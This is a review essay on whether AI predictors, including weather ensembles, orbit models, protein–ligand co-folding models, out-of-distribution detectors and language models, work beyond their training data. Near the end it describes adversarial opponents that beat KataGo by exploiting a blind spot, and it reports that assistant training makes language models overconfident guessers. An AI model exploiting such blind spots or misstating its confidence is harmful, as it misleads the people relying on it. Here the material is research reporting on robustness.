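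An ensemble forecast avoids this problem because it keeps the possible outcomes separate. If 40 of its 100 members go above 39°C, the forecast chance of breaking the record is 40%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it was not, so lower scores are better. The table shows Brier scores for three forecasters on many afternoons like the one above.

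| Stated chance of a record | Average score, all afternoons | Average score, record afternoons only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The honest forecaster scores best over all afternoons, but if a researcher counts only the afternoons when the record was broken, the forecaster who predicts a record every time scores best. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. A fair test has to include the afternoons when nothing unusual happened.

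Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem, so they also counted false alarms and separately checked only the cases where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record. HRES still did better. They expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble because those ensembles learn from the same historical data.

Averaging also does not fully explain the result. If a physics-based run were a random pick from the five temperatures, its squared error on record afternoons would average 18, compared with 10 for the forecast of 38°C. So if HRES had smaller errors on the records, it must have had better information, tended to forecast extremes, or been judged by a more favourable standard.

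The choice of reference data seems to matter a great deal for temperature. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured the AI models against ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather used to train them, but measured HRES against the European centre's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test on a coarser grid, using the same reference data for every model. For heat and cold records in ERA5, forecast two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when measured against the operational analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models against both references. The wind results are therefore stronger evidence that these AI models have a real weakness.

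### AI ensembles against a physics-based ensemble

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) compares ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022. Two AI systems, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, were tested against the European centre's 50-member physics-based ensemble, and against a version of that ensemble with a simple statistical correction based on its errors in 2018 and 2019.

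| | Physics-based ensemble | Physics-based, corrected | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat records hotter than every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 9–17% | 11–21% |
| Records observed for each one forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.97 | About 0.95 |
| Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | – | 14% | 24% | 21% |

During the European heatwave of July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than every member of the physics-based ensemble had predicted 12 hours earlier. The AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

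These results are good evidence against a general ceiling. However, much of the physics-based ensemble's trouble was that its forecasts were too narrow and too cool, which is fairly easy to correct. The correction removed almost all the difference in missed records, but the corrected ensemble then forecast records too often, and the AI ensembles still had clearly better Brier scores.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested how well four AI ensembles forecast the weather of 2022 as conditions went further beyond past records. They measured the margin by which each record was broken in units of the usual year-to-year variation at that place. For heat forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble when temperatures were at the old record, and 55–62% better when they were two units beyond it. For wind, the advantage shrank as the margin and the forecast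 range increased. Ten days ahead and two units beyond the record, two of the AI ensembles that had been better than the physics-based ensemble were nearly 5% worse. A smaller AI model was worse on wind throughout.

The AI ensembles' growing advantage for heat is weak evidence that they forecast extreme heat better when it occurs. At two units beyond the record, the physics-based ensemble forecast heat of that severity about eight times as often as it occurred, and most of the AI ensembles' improvement came from avoiding such false alarms. Only 28 cases went that far beyond the record, some of them probably from the same heatwave, and on these WeatherNext 2's forecasts scored 18% worse than the physics-based ones. The results for extreme cold are better evidence of skill on the events themselves. When cold did go two units beyond the old record, WeatherNext 2's average error score was about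 half that of the physics-based ensemble.

Fewer false alarms make a forecast more useful, but how much they matter depends on what a mistake costs. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compares heat, cold and wind warnings from HRES and the European centre's own AI model. HRES was more valuable where protection was cheap compared with the possible loss, because it detected more of the extremes, while the AI model was more valuable where protection was expensive, because it raised fewer false alarms. For a planner trying to avoid a catastrophe, protection is usually cheap compared with the possible loss.

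### Cyclones in the right place with winds too weak

The third reply, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), compared AI ensemble forecasts of cyclones with those from the European centre's physics-based ensemble. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast location more accurately than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. It also placed the areas of strongest wind more accurately. But its peak winds were too weak, and the physics-based ensemble came closer. ERA5 understates cyclone winds, so a model that reproduced this training data perfectly would understate them too.

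Location is also the easier part for a learned predictor because, as Sun and colleagues point out, large-scale winds mostly determine a cyclone's path, and those winds need not be rare even when the cyclone is. Unusual paths are harder to predict. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather forecast cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the few that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

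### One year and two versions of the weather

Both studies of how AI ensembles forecast record-breaking weather used a single year, 2022. That year included hundreds of thousands of cases but far fewer separate heatwaves, so a few large events can dominate a region's results. Wessel and colleagues also studied only temperature, which varies smoothly and is easier to forecast than a cloudburst.

The reference data are a bigger problem, because they differ on which records were broken. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both. Each AI model also did best against the dataset it was last trained on. The main results use the operational analysis, on which developers had fine-tuned both AI models. Against ERA5, most of the AI advantage disappeared, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier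 score for records three days ahead. In 2020, an older AI model trained only on ERA5 beat the physics-based ensemble against ERA5 but not against the operational analysis.

The choice of reference may also help explain why the two studies disagree. Wessel and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble forecast too few heat records, whereas Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast far too many extreme ones. Van Velthoven and colleagues defined their records from ERA5 and note that this may penalise a physics-based model whose simulated climate differs slightly from ERA5's.

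Wessel and colleagues also tested the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, a more independent test, and the AI ensembles again did better. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead. But because a forecast for a whole grid cell misses many local peaks, 50–52% of station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles. For the physics-based ensemble, the figure was 62–63%.

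The published conclusions still depend on which studies one counts. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 journal articles in November 2026 and concluded that physics-based models are still better at forecasting record-breaking events, though the evidence is narrow. Their formal review excludes preprints, so it leaves out the October replies. Physics World reported that Zhang's group is now running its own tests of AI ensembles. AI models still need physics-based ones. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that physics-based models help produce the AI models' training data and starting states, so if they deteriorated, the AI forecasts would too.

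### Local records and regimes absent everywhere

London had never recorded 40°C before July 2022, but a model trained on global data had learned from many hotter days in Spain and Iraq. Most of the records in these tests are local in this way. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that a local record may resemble conditions a model has met elsewhere, and that the atmosphere can be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record. Their results, and those of Wessel and colleagues, therefore can't show whether the models extrapolated or applied what they had learned from other regions (translocation).

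The experiment in which cyclones were deleted from the training data better imitates a regime absent everywhere, and FourCastNet failed it. None of these studies has repeated that experiment with one of the new AI ensembles, which would be the most informative next test. The October results show that learned predictors can forecast many events that are new to a place, but not whether the same models could forecast something new to the whole planet.

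*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) offers some evidence that they might. Its StormGen model generates possible rainfall patterns from the start of a storm. The researchers withheld the 96 storms with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and then generated 32 versions of each. The paper reports that many of these versions went beyond the boundary of the training data. But the researchers had told the model to produce an extreme storm, so it did not have to recognise that one was coming. The training data could also have included shorter storms that were as intense as the withheld ones.

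The models' success in forecasting weather that breaks local records is encouraging for planners when an action's effects have a parallel elsewhere. A city planning its first large reservoir, for example, can learn from thousands of existing ones, even if its valley has never held a lake. But this success is little evidence of how well the effects of actions with no parallel can be predicted.

### Constructing gray swans

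A predictor could also search for disasters that have not happened yet. Hakim and Agrawal (*Gray Swan Factory*, 2026) did this with NeuralGCM, which solves equations for the large-scale flow of air and corrects the result with a learned component. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north to Canada in September 2022, and looked for small changes to the weather that would have sent it towards the US East Coast, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. They found these changes with the same repeated adjustment that Vonich and Hakim used for their hindcasts.

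After 1,000 rounds, the altered Fiona turned sharply west and reached a pressure of 919 hPa within two days, compared with 940 for Sandy. Hakim and Agrawal then ran 1,000 forecasts with random changes of about the same size, and none came close to this storm. A directed search can therefore find a danger that an ordinary ensemble would miss.

The search does not estimate how likely the danger is. NeuralGCM's grid was also too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, although the storm remained stronger than Sandy on a finer grid. Hakim and Agrawal had to specify which disaster to search for. A planner could use this kind of search to look for ways a dam might overflow, but not to discover a harm that nobody had thought to look for.

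Combining a learned model with a physics-based one can supply the missing probabilities. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained an AI model on 100 years of a simplified simulated climate. When they used it alone to generate 50,000 summers, it got the frequency of heatwaves wrong, even for those expected about once a decade. They then used it only as a guide:

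1. They started 400 physics-based simulations.
2. At regular intervals, the AI model forecast which simulations were heading for a heatwave.
3. They copied the promising ones and stopped others.
4. They adjusted the final probabilities to allow for this selection.

The method accurately estimated how often heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years occur in the simulated climate, and for the rarest ones it needed roughly a hundredth of the usual computation. The AI model was good enough to rank the simulations even though its own statistics were wrong. Lancelin and colleagues do not establish how closely the rarest simulated heatwaves match those of the real world.

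## Experiments: accurate prediction without the underlying mechanism

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse, which was enough to predict where the planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also covers falling apples and tides. Developers train predictors to be accurate, and a predictor can achieve this by learning a rule like Kepler's without learning a law like Newton's. Researchers can check which it has learned by using systems whose mechanism they already know.

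### A model of orbits that did not learn gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems to predict planets' next positions from their past ones. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

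They then tested what else the model had learned, using what they call an inductive bias probe. When a model generalises from very few examples, its guesses reveal which cases it groups together. The probe has four steps:

1. Calculate the true state of each orbit, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that determine what happens next under Newton's laws.
2. Invent a quantity that depends only on this state, and work out its value for 100 examples.
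3. Train a copy of the model further on those examples, then have it predict the quantity for other orbits.
4. Repeat with 100 such quantities, and check whether orbits in similar states get similar predictions. A simple method that receives the true states sets the standard.

The model did badly, often giving similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

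A more direct test used the force itself, which by Newton's law is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² for two bodies a distance *r* apart. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on true forces from thousands of simulated solar systems and had it predict the remaining forces. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and three left out distance. With predictions from the simple method that received the true states, the search found the correct law every time, so the task was possible.

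Three general-purpose models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly on a small version of this test. Their training text covered Newton's law, but nobody told them that the numbers they had to predict were forces. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but it illustrates that a predictor can be trained on the right law and still not apply it.

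An experiment with the board game Othello suggests what the networks had learned instead. Vafa and colleagues took a network trained to predict moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept the details that mattered for predicting moves and lost others.

This partial knowledge was still useful. A transformer already trained on Othello moves learned to identify which player had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained on that task from scratch. The network therefore learned a good deal about the game by predicting moves, though less than its near-perfect record of legal moves would suggest.

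### Ellipses or forces

The orbit model failed partly because of its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the model had learned this only roughly, which would make it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force.

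In a simplified version of the task, researchers gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added small random errors to the positions during training so that the model learned to recover from its own mistakes, and they varied how many past positions it could use. When the model could use only the last two, they could compute the force almost perfectly from its internal activity with a simple formula. When it could use 100, they could compute the force less accurately, but they could compute the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly.

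So a general-purpose network can learn something close to Newton's law without anyone building the law in. But the network with 100 positions predicted more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise, so a developer choosing by accuracy would pick the network that fits ellipses.

The choice matters once someone disturbs an orbit. Suppose a spacecraft is about to hit an asteroid to change its course. A predictor that computes the force can calculate in advance where a given push would send the asteroid, while one that continues ellipses first needs enough data from the new orbit. Liu and colleagues did not show that their force-based network could make this calculation, and they only speculate that knowing the mechanism is necessary in very unfamiliar situations.

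### Why one regime may not reveal another

Better design cannot always make up for missing data. Imagine a marble in a tray with two hollows and a ridge between them. Let *x* be its position, with the ridge at 0 and the hollows at −1 and 1. Friction eventually brings the marble to rest in one hollow. All the starting states that lead to the same hollow form its basin of attraction. Suppose that every marble on record stayed to the right of the ridge, and consider two possible laws for the push of the slope:

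| | Law A | Law B |
|---|---|---|
| Push to the right of the ridge | *x* − *x*³ | *x* − *x*³ |
| Push to the left of the ridge | *x* − *x*³ | *x* |
| Marble released at −0.5 | Settles in the left hollow | Rolls away to the left for ever |

Both laws fit the records perfectly, and a million more marbles on the right would not help anyone choose between them. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this by proving that, for a broad class of systems with several basins, infinitely many smooth laws match the observed basins exactly but are wrong by at least some fixed amount elsewhere.

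They also trained three leading kinds of learned model on a standard system with two basins, using data from only one. The models reproduced the basin they were trained on and generally failed on the other, however much data the researchers added. Networks of the same design could learn the whole system from data on both basins. But when the researchers trained such networks further on only one basin, the error in the other rose about 20-fold, while the error in the first hardly changed.

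An extra assumption can make the inference possible. Suppose the modeller knows that the push is some combination of *x*, *x*² and *x*³. This rules out Law B, because its formula changes at the ridge. The path of a single marble on the right then determines the coefficient of each term, and the resulting formula predicts the left hollow. Göring and colleagues proved that one path is usually enough if the list of candidate terms contains the right ones. If the cubic term is missing, the method finds a law that is at best correct near the data. A very long list also fails, because many combinations then fit the data.

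Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, achieved something similar with much weaker assumptions. They studied systems with a setting that can change, such as the inflow to a chemical reaction. They assumed the setting affects only a few parts of the equations, and in a simple way. They also let its effect on where the system settles be separate from its effect on how fast the system gets there.

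Their models, trained only on cases in which one such reaction settled down, correctly predicted the points at which it would start and stop oscillating. In another test, they trained networks on Lorenz's three-variable system in its calm regime, some with limits on what the setting could affect and some without. Both kinds did about equally well in that regime. Beyond the point where chaos begins, the limited networks stayed close to the truth and the others failed, so a test within the calm regime could not have shown which to trust.

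A predictor might also acquire good assumptions from experience with other systems. Trede and colleagues cite a 2025 model by Christoph Hemmer and Daniel Durstewitz that forecasts systems it was not trained on and preserves their long-term statistics. Jeffrey Lai, Anthony Bao and William Gilpin introduced another model, Panda, the same year. It learned from about 20,000 artificial chaotic systems and can forecast others without further training.

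This is encouraging, because someone who has seen thousands of trays would probably guess that a ridge has a hollow on each side. But these models still need a record of the new system, and continuing that record is easier than predicting behavior in a regime the record doesn't cover. Experience with other trays makes Law A more plausible than Law B, but it doesn't rule out a tray made differently.

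### Molecules in altered pockets

Predicting how drugs bind to proteins is a test closer to practical use. Many medicines are small molecules that work by binding in a pocket on a protein. Chemists call such a molecule a ligand and its exact position in the pocket a pose. Physics-based docking programs search for poses in which the estimated forces favour binding. AlphaFold 3 and similar "co-folding" models predict the structure of the protein and ligand together, using patterns learned from known structures.

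The learned models are much more accurate on the usual tests. Researchers generally count a pose as correct if it is within 2 ångströms (0.2 millionths of a millimetre) of the measured one. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3 gets more than 93% of poses right and the docking program AutoDock Vina about 60% when both are told where the pocket is.

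Masters and colleagues altered the binding pockets of proteins to test whether the models had learned why ligands bind. One was CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They made three versions of CDK2, each with a different set of replacements for the 11 amino acids that touch ATP, and gave them to four co-folding models. They also ran physics-based simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay bound.

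| Replacement amino acids | Chance that ATP is bound in the simulations | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All put ATP in the pocket |
| The smallest kind (glycine) | 42% | All put ATP in the pocket |
| A bulky kind that fills the pocket (phenylalanine) | 0% | Two left ATP fully inside; the others moved it but kept it close |
| Kinds with very different properties | 0% | All put ATP in the pocket |

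The simulations suggest that ATP can still bind in the glycine case, so that result is not a clear mistake. The last two results are clear mistakes, and some of the predicted structures even had overlapping atoms. AlphaFold 3 behaved similarly on a set of 285 protein–ligand pairs. Of the poses it had originally predicted correctly, more than half stayed the same whichever change the researchers made.

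Masters and colleagues suspect that the models' inputs are partly responsible. Co-folding models use related proteins as input, and the search for these proteins probably returns the same top matches after a few amino acids are changed. The training data may also contribute, because they consist largely of structures in which a ligand did bind, which leaves the models few examples of failed binding to learn from.

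The models had learned some physics. When the researchers replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with increasingly positive ones, which the pocket should repel, AlphaFold 3 and another model eventually placed the molecule partly outside the pocket. The other two models' predictions hardly changed.

### Accuracy and distance from the training data

This weakness also appears with real protein–ligand structures. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) assembled Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 such structures released after the models' training data ended. For each structure, they looked for the most similar training example, counting a match only if a similar ligand was bound in a similar way in a similar pocket. All four models they tested did worse as the similarity fell.

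The unfamiliar cases were not harder in themselves, since a docking program did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar cases when it was given the protein in exactly the right shape. In practice, nobody knows that shape beforehand. Docking into AlphaFold 3's predicted shapes also got worse as cases became less similar to the training data.

For familiar cases, copying the pose of the most similar known ligand and adjusting it slightly was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3. This helps explain the models' high scores on other benchmarks, such as the older PoseBusters, where 87% of the structures are fairly similar to something in the training data.

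More training data and added physical rules each helped only partly. Boltz-2 was trained on more than 25,000 additional entries from the public database of protein structures. More of the test cases therefore resembled its training data, but its accuracy on the rest did not noticeably improve. Boltz-1x uses simple physical rules to steer its predictions away from impossible arrangements of atoms. This eliminated most of those arrangements, but the predicted poses were not correct more often.

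A newer system has narrowed the gap. Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-design company that helped develop AlphaFold 3, announced in February that its system IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar cases in Runs N' Poses. IsoDDE also located a hidden pocket in the protein cereblon from the protein's amino-acid sequence alone. Chemists had discovered this pocket only recently, after believing for 15 years that cereblon had one main place for a drug to bind.

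This is strong evidence against treating the earlier models' failures as permanent. But it doesn't show how much of the gap remains, since a doubling could be a rise from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%. The hardest group is also small, with only 76 of the 2,073 cases in Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a public version of the benchmark. And a system could score higher because it has learned more about the forces or because it has better examples to copy. Altered pockets like those of Masters and colleagues could help distinguish the two.

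### Can a machine learn every pattern in nature?

In his 2024 Nobel lecture, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, conjectured that a learning algorithm on an ordinary computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. He argued that natural things have come through a long process of selection. Evolution keeps proteins that fold reliably, and orbits and mountains last only if they are stable. What remains therefore has structure, which a learner can use instead of searching through every possibility.

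A protein chain could fold in an astronomical number of ways, yet AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the structures of many proteins unlike any whose structure was already known. Škrinjar and colleagues attribute this to billions of protein sequences, which contain evolutionary traces of which parts of a protein touch each other. Predictions are worse for proteins with no known relatives. Drug-like molecules have no comparable evolutionary record, and the models have been less accurate on them.

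None of the failures in these experiments refutes the conjecture. Liu and colleagues got a network to represent the force of gravity by changing its design, and Göring and colleagues' networks learned both basins once they had data from both. But a pattern that is easy to learn from the right data can be impossible to learn from the data a planner has. If every recorded marble stayed on the right, even a perfect learner would have to rely on its assumptions to choose between Law A and Law B.

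Hassabis's argument is also weaker for things that people design, because a new molecule or an altered protein has not undergone such selection. An optimist can reply that new molecules obey the same forces as old ones, so a predictor that had learned the forces could handle both. The simulations of CDK2 support this, since they ruled out binding in the crowded pocket without needing an example of it. Whether a trained predictor learns the forces depends on what its training rewards, and in the orbit experiments the network that represented the force more clearly scored lower.

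## Experiments: can a predictor tell when it is out of its depth?

A predictor that has learned only ellipses could still keep a planner safe if it detected that an asteroid's orbit had just changed and that its own usual method no longer applied. The planner could then stop, run a small trial or ask someone who knows more. This ability could make up for some missing foresight. AI weather ensembles have a form of it, because their members' forecasts spread out when the outcome is uncertain. But the FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones gave no such sign of uncertainty about Hurricane Lee.

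Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, say the simplest remedy is to detect unfamiliar inputs and decline to answer. Theorists have studied when such detection is possible.

### Why no detector catches everything

A typical detector reduces each input to a single score and raises an alarm if the score is unusual. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, apart from trivial cases, every such score has the same distribution on some unfamiliar sources as on the familiar one. The detector does no better than chance on those sources, even with a perfect model of the familiar distribution.

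Suppose a lottery machine should draw every number from 1 to 1,000 with equal probability, but it jams and draws 417 every time. If we score each draw by its probability under normal operation, every draw scores 1/1,000 whether or not the machine has jammed. The theorem applies to judging inputs one at a time. Anyone who watched five draws would notice the fault, but a planner about to do something irreversible may see only one input before acting.

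*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that a method trained only on familiar examples is not guaranteed to approach the best possible detector as its training data grow, if the unfamiliar inputs can be anything. The main obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. For example, a forager who has picked thousands of edible mushrooms may later come across a deadly species that sometimes looks identical to them. How cautious the forager should be depends on how common the deadly species is, which can't be learned from edible mushrooms alone.

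Garov and Chaudhuri proved that even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection can remain impossible with any amount of data, because unfamiliar inputs may lie arbitrarily close to familiar ones. Detection becomes possible if every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance from all the familiar ones. The detector can then accept anything within that distance of a training example and flag everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it rarely flags a familiar one. Smoothly varying probabilities can also make detection possible.

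Fang and colleagues likewise found that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ in content and style, but concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Their longer paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the impossibility results to detectors that only rank inputs by how strange they are. A planner can't use familiar data to confirm that unfamiliar cases will differ this clearly. Detection also requires the danger to affect something the predictor measures.

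### Guarantees for a predictor that may decline to answer

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Suppose a program for reading X-rays answers 800 of 1,000 test cases and gets 16 wrong. Its error rate is 2% on the cases it answers, and a doctor handles the other 200. A higher threshold would usually reduce the number of errors but leave more cases for the doctor.

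Conformal prediction instead attaches a margin of error to each answer. A courier company that wants its arrival times to be right 90% of the time could do the following:

1. Set aside 99 past deliveries that the predictor did not learn from.
2. Record how far each predicted arrival time was from the real one.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, say 12 minutes.
4. Give each new customer the predicted time, plus or minus 12 minutes.

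If the next delivery comes from the same distribution as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places, however poor the predictor is. In general, with *n* past cases and an allowed failure rate α, the margin is the past error whose rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

Both methods depend on new cases resembling the old ones. If snow closed the roads, the courier's 90% would no longer be justified, and neither would the X-ray program's 2% after a comparable change in its data. If statisticians know how conditions have changed, they can restore the courier's guarantee by giving more weight to past deliveries made in similar weather. They can also widen the margin after each miss, which keeps the long-run share of misses on target. Neither correction helps with a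 single irreversible action under conditions that nobody has recorded.

The 90% is also an average. If 5% of deliveries go to an island, the company could miss the stated time on every one of them and still keep its promise overall.

### Images that a model has never seen

Training a model to estimate how probable images are, then flagging the improbable ones, can fail badly as a way to spot unfamiliar images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, on photographs of house numbers. The model gave the house numbers higher probabilities than new photographs of animals and vehicles, by an average of about 1.1 bits for each of the 3,072 values in an image, or some 3,300 bits per image. Two other kinds of model also gave the house numbers higher probabilities.

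Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the house-number images varying less in brightness and colour. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute it to errors in the probabilities the model learned, because no one would expect to find a house number in a collection of animal and vehicle images, however large.

Another test uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. It adds noise to an image and measures how well the model restores it. This test can fail because unfamiliar images can be easier to restore than familiar ones. Suppose all the training data lie at −1 or +1 on a line, and an unfamiliar point lies at 0. Heavy noise hides whether a point started at −1 or +1, so the model's estimate falls near 0, which is close to the unfamiliar point but far from the familiar ones. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) therefore combines the restoration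 error with a measure of how strongly the model's internal activity changes in response to small changes in the image.

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DUO averaged 0.897 over 12 pairs of image collections, compared with 0.838 for the best earlier method of its kind. But it scored only 0.544 when the familiar images were the everyday objects and animals of CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar ones were celebrities' faces.

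Large general-purpose image models do better. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested three sizes of one such model, DINOv3, by measuring how far its internal description of an image lay from those of familiar images. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images with this simple distance.

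| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Small model | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, similar photographs of other things | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| 200 ImageNet categories and NINCO, a harder set of other categories | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

Scale therefore helps most where detection is hardest, which is good evidence for optimists. But DINOv3 had learned from a vast collection of images, so the "unfamiliar" pictures were probably new only to the detector's reference set. Success may depend on experience gained elsewhere, as with the weather records that London broke in 2022. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a cleaner test that leaves whole categories out of the training data and uses them as the unfamiliar inputs. This is hard to do with a model trained on much of the internet.

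A detector can also have a high AUROC and still miss many unfamiliar images. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) scored 0.84 on NINCO, but when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 61% of the unfamiliar ones. On pictures of textures, which look much less like the familiar images, it scored 0.97 and accepted 18%.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that small improvements can't fix many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane "dog" with high confidence, because its training never required it to learn the features that would set an aeroplane apart. Its confidence reflects only which of the two labels fits better.

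More data can make detectors worse if they measure disagreement among the models consistent with the data. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, adding more examples of these reduced disagreement even on inputs unlike any in the training data, so detection got worse. Scaling up reduced the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images in a model's internal descriptions, but slowly. On one hard test, even with the largest model's descriptions, no detector could get its error down to 5%. DINOv3, which is newer than any model in that test, may do better.

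### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

A Go program forecasts its chance of winning and can check that forecast by searching through future moves. KataGo, one of the strongest programs, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo typically kept rating its position as winning until it was too late to save the stones.

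The attack still worked when KataGo's search was increased to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned to carry it out without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer then added examples of such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports what happened when researchers trained new opponents against the repaired versions:

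| KataGo version | Positions examined per move | Games the new opponent won |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The repairs to KataGo made the attack harder but didn't eliminate it, although people can easily see how to respond to the positions involved. Later versions may be harder to exploit. Because the opponents searched for KataGo's errors, their results don't show how often it misjudges ordinary games.

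Even without an opponent, a planner's own search can lead it to plans that its model overrates. Suppose it compares 1,000 equally good plans using forecasts with independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the plan with the best forecast will look better than it is by about 3.2 standard deviations of the forecast error. A planner that always picks the plan with the best forecast therefore tends to choose plans that its model overrates.

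### Language models' confidence in their answers

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and co-authors at Anthropic tested how well language models can state their chances of being right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises the work, reporting that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could assess their own answers. The team also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer. The models could partly do this for new kinds of question, but their predictions were less well calibrated there.

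Training a language model to act as an assistant can damage its calibration. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on a multiple-choice test. The average gap was under one percentage point before this training and about seven points afterwards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that models systematically overestimate how often they are right, partly because training from human ratings rewards confident answers.

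In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a related reason. Most tests award one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, and developers who train for high scores will get models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the main tests. If a wrong answer lost three points, for example, a guess with probability *p* of being right would score *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 75%.

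If they are right, much of the overconfidence comes from incentives that developers could change, and more capable models need not be overconfident. Larger language models also seem better at recognising unfamiliar requests. Barkley and colleagues used Qwen3 models to detect questions outside a fixed list of topics, and the AUROC of their distance measure rose from 0.856 with the smallest model to 0.903 with one about seven times larger.

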